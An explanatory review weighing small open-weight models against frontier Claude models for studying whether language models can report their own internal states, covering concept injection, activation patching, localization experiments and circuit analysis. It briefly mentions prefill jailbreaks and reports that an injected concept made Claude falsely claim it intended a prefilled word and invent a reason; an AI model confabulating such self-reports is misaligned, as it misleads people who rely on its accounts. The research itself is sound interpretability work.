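# Small open models or frontier models for research on machine self-knowledge

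## What machine self-knowledge is and how it is tested

Research on machine self-knowledge examines whether a language model can report correctly on its own internal states, and how it does so. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To do this it computes many intermediate values, called activations, which never appear in the output. When a model writes "I am not sure about this", the words may depend on those activations, or they may only copy the way people write about themselves. Related research tests whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy and whether it can predict its own behaviour. In experiments on internal states, the researcher puts a known state into the network and then asks the model about it.

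Choosing a model for such an experiment involves a trade-off between access and capability. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used three models whose weights anyone can download. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, has about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers could swap out the output of each of its roughly 1,150 attention heads in turn and measure the effect on the model's reports. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models and got the best results from the two most capable, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey could intervene on their activations because he works at Anthropic. The company does not publish the weights, so outsiders can only send these models text and read the replies.

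### Definitions of introspection

The most permissive definition comes from *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), which counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state to the report. Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two cases. In the first, they asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They attribute this answer to imitation of human writers. The second case concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each next token is. At a low setting, Gemini Pro 1.0 estimated that its temperature was low and gave as its reason that its recent responses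 had been consistent and focused. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the estimate.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider this definition too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She reads it and correctly says that she has a fever. The fever caused her answer, but this is hardly introspection, because anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer. The paper's stricter definition requires a process that yields information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with equal or less computation. This advantage is usually called privileged access.

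They then tested four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families on the temperature task. Each model wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and judged whether its own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a further experiment, the models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models, and no better than chance at either. However, temperature is hard for a model to detect because it is applied after all the layers have finished, so it affects the network only through text already written. Failure on this task is therefore weak evidence about whether models can report states that the network itself computes.

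The choice of model also affects the comparison with a third party. Even if a closed model's report about itself is more accurate than any outside observer's, a measurement of its activations that takes little compute might be more accurate than the report once the weights are public.

Lindsey sets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state must be true.
- Grounding: the description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that describes itself as a transformer because training taught it the phrase is accurate but ungrounded.
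- Internality: the causal influence must not run through the model's own earlier output. A model that infers from its strange replies that somebody has jailbroken it (tricked it out of its safety training) fails this criterion, and so does Gemini's temperature estimate.
- Metacognitive representation: before or while it produces the report, the model must internally register the fact that it is in the state.

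A model can appear to report a thought without meeting the last criterion. Suppose a researcher stimulates neurons that push a model toward the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The reply might begin as usual with "I am thinking about" and then end in "love" because of the push. The model need not have registered the push before producing the word. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it detects an unexpected thought, since a push toward "love" does not translate directly into a "yes". He concedes that this gives only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

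A workable definition of introspection is a model's report of its own internal state that is accurate, caused by that state (grounding), and not inferred from text that others could read (internality). A report can meet this definition even if the model has no metacognitive representation of the state, or if a third party could report the state just as accurately.

### The parts of a transformer

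The models in these experiments are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, describe the design as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel. This channel is the residual stream: at each token position there is a running vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. If h_ℓ stands for the stream after layer ℓ, then

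h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP layer).

An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each position it can see, turns the matches into weights, uses them to mix the "values" from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. Because every component adds its contribution to one running sum, a researcher can remove, replace or insert a single contribution and let the rest of the computation proceed.

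### Concept injection

Concept injection uses exactly this property. Lindsey's protocol, which later studies have largely copied, starts with a vector for a concept. He gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the last token before the reply. He does the same for 100 baseline words, such as "desks" and "glaciers", and takes the mean. The difference is the steering vector for bread:

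v = a(bread) − mean of a(baseline words).

The subtraction removes what all such prompts have in common and leaves, roughly, what is particular to bread. During the test he adds the vector to the stream at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + α·v.

In a made-up model whose stream holds only three numbers, suppose the activation for bread is (2, 5, 1) and the baseline mean is (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the mean gives the steering vector (1, 4, 0), and injecting it at strength 2 turns an activation of (3, 0, 2) into (5, 8, 2). Zou and colleagues use a variant, h′ = h + α‖h‖v, where v has length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of the original activation, so α is the size of the added vector relative to that activation.

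In the prompt, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before that question and continues through the reply, while control trials use the same text with no injection. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread through the network, with 50 trials for each combination. When the injection was weak, the model usually denied detecting a thought. Strong injections produced garbled text or replies dominated by the concept. For example, one model injected with "dust" described a faint speck of dust. Headline rates in this literature often come from the best layer and strength found in such a search, so they describe a model at its best setting, not a typical one.

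A second language model usually grades the replies. Lindsey's grader accepted a reply only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected concept, named the right one, and made the claim before or while naming it. The rule about order protects internality, because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text. Lindsey also checked for a yes-bias, a shift toward affirmative answers whatever the question, by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

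*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of how open models produce such reports, defines four rates. Here they are with numbers from an invented experiment of 100 injection trials and 100 control trials, plus 100 more injection trials for the last row:

| Measure | What it counts | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Injection trials in which the model claims a detection | 36 of 100 |
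| False positive rate | Control trials in which the model claims a detection | 4 of 100 |
| Introspection rate | Injection trials with both a claimed detection and the right concept | 18 of 100 |
| Forced identification rate | Injection trials with the right concept, when the researcher has already written the opening "Yes, I detect an injected thought" | 45 of 100 |

The detection rate has to be read alongside the false positive rate. If a model claimed a detection in 70 injection trials and 70 control trials, its answers would carry no information about the injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* credits a model with introspective awareness only where detections exceed false positives. Lindsey's summary score subtracts the false positive rate from the rate of correct identification, which in the invented case gives 18 − 4 = 14 points. The gap between 18 for identification and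 45 for detection shows why researchers keep the two measures separate. If an experimenter pushes a model toward "bread" in a late layer, the model will unsurprisingly output the word "bread". To answer yes on injection trials and no on control trials, however, the network has to compute something about whether its state fits the context.

Studies also use different denominators. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, exclude garbled, off-topic and hallucinated replies when calculating detection rates. If 10 of the 100 invented injection trials had ended in such replies, the detection rate would be 36 of 90 (40%) by their method and 36 of 100 (36%) over all trials.

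Zou and colleagues use a localization task, which needs neither a grader nor a yes-or-no question. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, the experimenter injects a vector at one of them or at none, and the model must give the label of the affected token or answer "none". The researchers read the answer from the scores for the first output token, before the model has written anything from which it could infer the injection. Guessing among the ten positions is right 10% of the time, and a general bias toward "yes" would not help the model identify the correct one.

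### Tools for tracing a report to its cause

A correct report shows that the injection affected the output, but not which parts of the model carried the effect. Activation patching is the most direct way to find them. The researcher runs the same prompt with an injection and without one (the clean run), stores the activations from both runs, and then repeats one run with a single component's output replaced by its value from the other. If a model localizes 60% of injections correctly, but only 40% when one attention head's output is replaced by its value from the clean run, that head accounts for 20 points of the accuracy. The researcher can also place a head's output from the injected run into the clean run, which may be enough to cause a false report.

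Heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder, which is meant to avoid this problem, is a separately trained approximation of an MLP layer. It takes the same input and reproduces the output through a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. Researchers can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but they are then studying an approximation. Barez and colleagues report that when cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers at once, replaced all the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model, the top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The compute needed also rises steeply with model size. A full set for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9B took about 3,844 hours on H100 processors, and by their formula, a model twice as deep and twice as wide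 needs transcoders with nearly 16 times as many parameters.

The logit lens takes much less computation. It takes the network's final step, which converts the residual stream into scores for each possible next token, and applies it to the stream at an earlier layer. The result shows which token scores highest at that layer, for example "yes" in the middle layers even when the final answer is "no". Barez and colleagues warn that middle layers may encode information in a format that doesn't suit the final step, and that a word the lens finds may play no part in the model's computation.

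All of these tools, and concept injection itself, require access to the activations.

### Training stages and size classes

Two models of equal size can behave differently in these tests because of how their developers trained them. Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant, commonly through supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference training (learning from pairs of a better and a worse answer) and reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers). None of the base models that Lindsey tried had a net score above zero. A comparison of models by size therefore has to hold post-training constant, which is hard with closed models whose training recipes are secret.

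The models fall into four classes, mostly by parameter count. Small models have up to about 14 billion parameters and include all three that Zou and colleagues used, which have 4, 8 and 12 billion. Mid-sized models have about 24 to 72 billion and include Gemma3-27B, the main subject of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Large open models have more than 200 billion parameters and published weights. Lederman and Mahowald studied two of these, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Frontier models are a developer's most capable, as Claude Opus 4.1 was when Lindsey tested it. Developers usually keep the weights of these models closed and seldom disclose their size.

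The size boundaries are conventions that vary between authors. Lederman and Mahowald write of "smaller models" when discussing an earlier experiment by Vogel, who used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. That model is much smaller than one with 405 billion parameters but eight times the size of Qwen3-4B.

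## The case for small open models

Small open models have few enough attention heads that a researcher can patch every one in turn to find which ones a self-report depends on. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads (32 in each of 36 layers), LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,024, and Gemma-3-12B has 768. At 1,000 trials per head, a full sweep of Qwen3-4B takes about 1.15 million runs. Zou and colleagues used 1.62 million trials per model for just one experiment, and they did all their work on a single machine with eight Nvidia A40 processors. Larger models have more heads and need more computation per run. With ten times as many heads and a hundred times the computation per run, the same sweep would take a thousand times as much computation.

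### Controls and repeatability

Because runs are cheap, researchers can also afford controls. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) explains that published weights let researchers alter a component themselves, so they know what changed, where and by how much, and can check the model's report against the change they made. Psychologists cannot set a particular representation in a person's brain and then ask the person about it.

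Ferrara made more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, each of which fits on a single 48-gigabyte processor. Ferrara compared every real intervention with a sham run in which nothing changes, a random change meant to disrupt the computation equally, and a copy of the model that sees only the visible text. The random change matched the real intervention's disruption in only one model. The models' reports were uninformative. In the two models Ferrara tested most, an intervention trial got a higher detection score than a sham trial 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

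A null result like this could mean that the test was not sensitive enough, or that the activations held nothing to report. Ferrara tested both explanations, using checks that need access to the activations. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that he had fine-tuned to report such changes correctly classified all 100 interventions and all 100 sham interventions on directions it had not seen in training. A simple classifier applied to the activations detected the interventions with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in the other.

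Open models also let other people check what a study did. *Introspection or entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, re-examined concept injection, and a commenter who read the code behind it found that the code steered the model at every position after the injection point, even while the model was writing its reply. The commenter's own group had switched the steering off before that stage, so some of the post's objections did not apply to their results. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) had less to work from when it tried to reproduce, on open models, a published result about how a language model plans a line of poetry. The original gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the replication had to reconstruct them. It reproduced the shape of the original curve but did not find the internal features meant to explain it.

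Zou and colleagues have released their code, their data splits and the scripts for every figure and table. Shared models also make methods easier to compare. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses four open models of 117 million to 8 billion parameters, though it warns that the smallest, GPT-2 Small, may work differently from larger ones.

### What the three small models could report

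The experiment by Zou and colleagues is the best example so far of what this approach can do. It uses the localization task described earlier, in which the model names which of ten tokens received an injection or answers "none". *Introspection or confusion?*, a post about testing small models with control questions, attributes their apparent detections on yes-or-no questions to noise, which is one reason to prefer the localization task.

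The researchers first searched for the layer and strength at which each model localized injections best. They tried eight strengths at every layer, with 1,000 trials per combination, or 288,000 trials for Qwen3-4B alone. The best layer was the fourth in Qwen and the first in LLaMA and Gemma, and the best strengths added a vector three to six times as long as the activation it altered.

They then used six sets of labels (digits, letters and number words, each in normal or shuffled order) to make sure the models were not relying on a fixed link between label and position. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of injections the model localized correctly, and the second is the percentage of clean trials on which it answered "none".

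| Labels | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 48 / 97 | 72 / 70 | 84 / 93 |
| Letters | 62 / 93 | 46 / 97 | 70 / 100 |
| Number words | 65 / 90 | 55 / 93 | 82 / 97 |
| Shuffled digits | 44 / 90 | 36 / 13 | 62 / 90 |
| Shuffled letters | 49 / 93 | 30 / 77 | 58 / 97 |
| Shuffled number words | 58 / 73 | 27 / 27 | 39 / 50 |
| Mean | 54 / 89 | 44 / 63 | 66 / 88 |

Every localization figure is well above the 10% chance level, but the results on clean trials, where nothing was injected, are less reassuring. Each clean figure is based on only 30 prompts. With shuffled digits, LLaMA correctly answered "none" on only 4 of them, and on the other 26 it reported an injection that had not happened. It still localized real injections better than chance in that setting, but its answers were almost no help in telling whether an injection had happened. Gemma was right on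 at most half of the clean trials with shuffled number words.

The averages also describe concepts that Zou and colleagues had picked because the models localized them well. They started with nearly all the English words in each model's vocabulary, kept the 3,000 with the highest accuracy in a first round, and then kept the best 300 after a longer round. The test used 100 of those 300, with different tokens and prompts from the ones used for screening. For comparison, they drew 100 concepts from the bottom 300 of the 3,000. With ordered digits, localization accuracy for these was 2% in Qwen, 21% in LLaMA and 18% in Gemma. Even these concepts had passed the first round, so a typical word may do no better. Selecting concepts this way is reasonable for studying how the reports work when they succeed, but it makes 54%, 44% and 66% poor estimates of how often these models notice an arbitrary injected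 concept.

Selection also weakens one of the paper's controls. When the researchers injected random directions of the same length instead of concept vectors, localization fell to 0.8%, 6.7% and 0%, and the models claimed an injection about as rarely as on clean trials. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, which should respond to any large disturbance. However, they had screened the concepts for success but not the random directions, so the screening may explain some of the gap.

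Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, got a very different result with random directions. They used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, whose developers publish the weights from every stage of training. The task was to identify which of nine sentences the researchers had altered, with no "none" option. With the injection at the first layer, the 32-billion-parameter base model was right 89.6% of the time. Half of those trials used random directions, so accuracy on them must have been at least 79%. Moving the injection six layers deeper cut overall accuracy to 37.7%.

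Rubin and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could identify the altered sentence 37% of the time in an untrained network, compared with 11% when they shuffled the labels. A disturbance in the first layers evidently leaves a trace that is easy to follow through the rest of the network. Zou and colleagues made their injections at the first layer in two of their three models, so those two models' success may not extend to states that arise midway through ordinary processing.

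These choices may also explain why Ferrara found nothing. Both studies used LLaMA-3.1-8B, but Ferrara asked whether anything had changed, did not select directions that the models reported well, and, in the runs that compared depths, intervened no earlier than layer 8.

### Gate heads and router heads

To find out how the models produce their answers, Zou and colleagues first examined the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. In the middle layers, trials that would end in a position report were already distinguishable from trials that would end in "none". The position that had received the injection became clear later, changing abruptly from one layer to the next. They therefore searched the middle layers for heads that affect whether the model reports an injection, and the layers around that change for heads that affect which position it chooses.

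Zou and colleagues used gradient descent to find the first group, because the seven layers they searched in Qwen contain 224 heads and there are more than 10^38 ways to choose 32 of them. They gave each head an adjustable score, swapped the outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads, and tuned the scores while keeping the model fixed. One search looked for heads whose outputs from an injected run make the model report a position when placed in a clean run. The other looked for heads whose clean outputs make the model answer "none" when placed in an injected run. Zou and colleagues call the heads from both searches gate heads. They chose 32 because it was the smallest number they tried at which the selected heads clearly beat random heads from the same layers in both directions and in all three models. The 32 heads are 2.8% of the heads in Qwen, 3.1% in LLaMA and 4.2% in Gemma.

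Restoring the gate heads to their clean values raised the share of "none" answers on injected trials from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in LLaMA and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. The researchers chose the heads using only ordered digits, but the effect went in the same direction under all six label sets.

The one-at-a-time sweep did find the heads that select a position. Swapping most heads barely changed accuracy, but one head in LLaMA and two each in Qwen and Gemma stood out, all in the layer where position information jumps. After an injection, these router heads attend more strongly to the token just after the altered one. When Zou and colleagues forced them to attend to the token after a different candidate, the answer moved to that candidate on 63% of trials in Qwen and 70% in LLaMA, but on only 36% in Gemma, where the answer stayed at the original position on 28%.

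The crossed patching experiment tests the division of labour directly. The researchers run the prompt twice, for example with an injection at position 2 and then with one at position 7. They then patch the gate-head outputs from the first run and the router-head outputs from the second into a clean run. If the router heads choose the position, the model should answer 7. Over all such pairs, Qwen and LLaMA named the router's position on 38% of trials and Gemma on 40%, while all three named the gate's position on only 3% to 5%.

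The result is less clear in LLaMA. The published rates imply that about 76% of Qwen's position reports named the router's position, compared with 66% of Gemma's and 51% of LLaMA's. Most of LLaMA's other reports were spread over the eight positions unrelated to either injection, which is consistent with its tendency to report injections on clean trials.

Zou and colleagues also supplied the two groups of heads separately. The table shows how often each model reported any position, right or wrong.

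| Run | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, unmodified | 11% | 37% | 12% |
| Clean run with router outputs from an injected run | 14% | 43% | 10% |
| Clean run with gate outputs from an injected run | 36% | 68% | 43% |
| Clean run with both | 50% | 74% | 62% |
| Injected run, unmodified | 62% | 75% | 76% |

Router outputs carry the position, but alone they have very little effect on whether a report appears. The gate heads matter much more. In Qwen and Gemma, the two groups together close only about 77% of the gap between a clean run and an injected one, so other parts of the network must account for the rest. In LLaMA, they close nearly all of the gap, although it was much smaller to begin with.

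### Why some concepts are easier to localize

An attention head scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's key and the head's query. An injection changes the keys, and the change affects the score only to the extent that it points along the query. In a hypothetical head with the query (1, 0), a concept that changes a key by (4, 3) raises the score by 4, before scaling. A concept that changes the key by (0, 5) has no effect on the score, even though both changes have length 5.

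Zou and colleagues found roughly this difference between the well-localized and poorly localized concepts. They broke the key changes in the gate heads into components ordered by size. The largest component was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the well-localized concepts, but its overlap with the query was 1.2 to 1.8 times as large. As a result, the attention score of the token after the injection changed 1.8 to 5.3 times as much. The values that the heads mix together also differed little in size and more in alignment.

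The researchers then removed the five largest components of the value changes from the gate heads' output. For well-localized concepts, correct answers fell from 48% to 5% in Qwen and from 84% to 14% in Gemma, but only from 69% to 57% in LLaMA, another sign that the account fits LLaMA less well. This experiment shows that the components contribute to the reports. Zou and colleagues never changed the alignment itself, so they did not test whether better alignment makes a concept easy to localize.

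### What would count as a full circuit

Zou and colleagues can say much more about their models than anyone outside Anthropic can say about Claude, but they have not traced the whole computation. They studied attention heads but not MLP layers, and they patched only at the last token of the prompt. They have not explained how the disturbance gets from the altered token to the next one. But they worked with the models' own components, whereas the transcoder circuit that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes in Gemma3-27B depends on a trained approximation.

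There are standard ways to measure how complete a circuit is. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses two fractions, both based on the probability P that a model gives to the expected token:

F = P(circuit alone) / P(full model)

C = P(full model with the circuit removed) / P(full model)

F measures faithfulness and C measures completeness, and a perfect circuit has F = 1 and C = 0. If the full model gives the token a probability of 0.80, the circuit alone 0.76 and the rest of the model 0.16, then F is 0.95 and C is 0.2. *Sparse Transformer* reports these same two scores for a circuit of only 11 neurons, but in a language model designed to be easy to analyze. Zou and colleagues did not run the comparable test of switching off everything outside the gate and router heads.

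Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, ran such a test on the base version of Qwen3-4B, using a task unrelated to introspection. The prompt labels a few sentences with made-up words such as "foo" and "bar", and the model has to label a new sentence. With only 79 attention heads left working at the final position, the model kept about 60% of its preference for the right label. Matching the full model's performance took another 110 heads, for a total of 189, or 16% of the model's heads. The task was only a choice between two labels, and the test didn't cover the model's processing earlier in the prompt.

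Their work also shows that testing heads one at a time can miss a group whose members each have a small effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, they removed 288 heads individually, and none changed the model's preference by more than 0.12 (in units of log-probability). Removing 24 of those heads together changed it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. Zou and colleagues found their router heads by testing one at a time, so they could have missed many weaker heads that also help select the position. Testing every pair of heads in Qwen3-4B would take 662,976 comparisons, and testing every larger group is impossible.

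Even a circuit that passed all these tests might not be the only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a network can contain several circuits with few parts in common that reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well. In each model, the two searches for gate heads selected 32 heads each, but only 16 to 18 of these were the same. Some difference is natural because the searches had different goals, but a list of 32 heads is probably better read as one workable selection than as the complete set.

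"Full circuit analysis" of a 4-billion-parameter model is therefore an overstatement if it means accounting for everything that produces a report. But small models make it practical to measure how much an account leaves out and to look for the rest. Gao and Gao started with 67 heads, found that these did not match the full model, and screened for more until the circuit did, all on a single H100 processor.

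## The case for frontier models

If the ability to report internal states comes with general capability, a small model may lack it no matter how thoroughly researchers study that model. The gate and router heads that Zou and colleagues found help explain how three small models report where a disturbance is. Claude Opus 4.1 has sometimes identified an injected concept in its own words, without a list to choose from. Even a complete circuit for locating disturbances could leave this ability to identify concepts unexplained. On this view, a rough explanation of a model that can report its internal states is more useful than a complete explanation of one that only gives similar answers.

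The argument rests on the empirical claim that more capable models report their states better. The main evidence comes from four experiments in which Lindsey compared nine released Claude models: Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7, the newer version of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 3 and Haiku 3. He also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions, which had the same pre-training but different post-training meant to minimize refusals.

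### Injected thoughts

The first experiment used the concept-injection protocol described earlier. Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at its best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. With 50 trials per setting, that is roughly 10 successes. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other released models had lower success rates, which Lindsey plots but does not give as numbers. None of the released models claimed an injection in 100 control trials.

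Even the best model at its best setting failed four times out of five. Some failures were odd. With "ocean" injected, the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. With "amphitheaters" injected in a late layer, it denied detecting anything, used the word, remarked that this was strange and changed its answer. This counts as a failure under the grader's rule about order.

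Ten successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. Lindsey wanted to rule out the possibility that the injection just makes the model inclined to mention a word, and that claiming a detection is the easiest way to do so. A variant of the prompt therefore told Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected no injection. The model could then mention the word without claiming a detection, but the success rate was similar, at 18% of 50 trials.

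The absence of false positives depends more on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes on 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that the model was aware of the injected concept.

Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It also detected some random directions, but only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, whereas concept vectors worked at strength 2. Even then it reported a detection on only 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named had no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up those words, although the detections may have been genuine.

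Opus 4.1's 20% success rate is lower than the localization accuracy of the three small models, but the tests were very different. Lindsey chose his 50 words at random instead of screening them for success, and Opus 4.1 had to name the concept rather than pick one of ten positions. A 20% rate may still be enough for studying mechanisms, because a thousand injections would give about 200 successes to compare with 800 failures.

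### Thoughts, text and unintended words

An injected concept might make a model misread its input, as if the word "bread" were on the page. To test this, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept across the tokens of a sentence, then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. Each of the 50 sentence-concept pairs counted as a success only if the model passed both tests. The copy had to be exact. A grader matched the named word to the closest of ten options, so a guess would pass that test 10% of the time.

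Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but all the models did well above chance, so this ability is not confined to the most capable models. It also depends on wording, since the Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

The third experiment used prefilling, in which a user writes part of the model's reply. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. It could have worked this out by rereading the conversation, where "bread" did not fit.

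To test whether the model also used its earlier activations, Lindsey injected the concept of bread on the sentence's tokens, before the prefilled word. The text stayed the same, but Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching concept reduced disavowals more than injecting an unrelated one did. Injecting the matching concept after the prefilled word had no such effect. Disavowals fell most in Opus 4 and 4.1, but they also fell in many of the other models.

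This is arguably the strongest of the four results, because someone who saw only the transcript could not tell the two conditions apart. The ability also has a plausible everyday use, since people use prefilled replies to jailbreak models. However, the injection made the model falsely claim that it had intended a word that Lindsey had chosen. The experiment shows that such claims depend on internal states, but not that they are usually accurate.

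The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting at the layer that worked best in the first two experiments did not work in this one. Lindsey concludes that different mechanisms are involved, and thinks the most mundane explanation is several narrow circuits, some perhaps borrowed from other tasks. That would weaken the argument for frontier models, because a small model might have one of these circuits in full and lack the others.

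### Deliberate control of internal states

In the fourth experiment, Lindsey told models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured how closely the activations on the sentence's tokens aligned with the vector for that word. In every model, the alignment was stronger after "think about" than after "don't think about", and in most it stayed above the baseline even after "don't". Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had nearly the same effect as a direct instruction. Sentences that merely mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums", produced a smaller difference between their positive and negative versions, or none.

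This experiment involves no self-reports, and Lindsey accepts that it may not require introspection at all. The more capable models also did no better, as the difference between the two instructions was typically larger in the earlier, less capable ones. The newer models differed in the last layer, where the word's representation had faded to baseline in Opus 4.1 but was still present in the Claude 3 models, as if they were about to output it.

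### How far the results follow capability

Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best in the first three experiments, but they are successive versions of the same model line, so they are closer to one data point than two. Among the other models, Lindsey found no strong relation between capability and scores on injected thoughts. Differences among those models would be hard to measure anyway, because with 50 trials each, a gap between 20% and 10% is only about 1.4 standard errors.

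Post-training also made a large difference. Some helpful-only versions reported injections on many control trials, but those of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had significantly more true detections than false ones. A helpful-only version shares its pre-training with the released model, so any gap between them must come from post-training. Lindsey observes that some older released models are reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. A low score may therefore reflect reluctance, but he warns that the models he tested differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

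The comparison supports only the claim that the best results came from the most capable models available at the time. It does not show that the ability rises steadily with capability, and it gives even less reason to think that models below some size lack it. Open model families allow a cleaner test for such a size threshold because their sizes are public.

### Which representations Claude can put into words

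*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out that Lindsey did not investigate the mechanisms behind his results. A later Anthropic study shows how much researchers can do with access to frontier models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which of a model's internal representations it can put into words. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

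Their tool, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream h_ℓ would change the final layer at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

W_U is the network's final conversion into token scores, norm is the usual rescaling before that step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged. Averaging over many prompts identifies the words that an activation tends to make the model produce at some point, whether or not they come next.

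Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Typically only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this small part the J-space. They compare it to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory in which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. The J-space resembles such a workspace only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

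To test whether a model's reports depend on the representations the lens reads, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens readout before the model answered. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the activation and left the rest unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby" would then have 0.5 of "Soccer" and 3 of "Rugby". After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

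A second test used facts that the model needs but does not output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal representation changed the answer from 8 to 6.

For both tests, the researchers also obtained concept vectors without the lens and split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The first results column shows how often the new item entered the model's five most likely answers. The second shows how often the answer to a two-step question changed to match the swap.

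| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming result partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output. The two-step result is less predictable, since the model never says the word "spider". The more informative finding is that only a small part of a representation is involved. In the naming test, the part inside the J-space made up only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance but had nearly all of the effect.

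What the model can report also depends on the question. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed-width lines and broke the lines in roughly the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the length, which the model gave as 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but not where the model broke its lines. A model can evidently use a quantity that isn't in a form it can report, and a question can put the quantity into that form.

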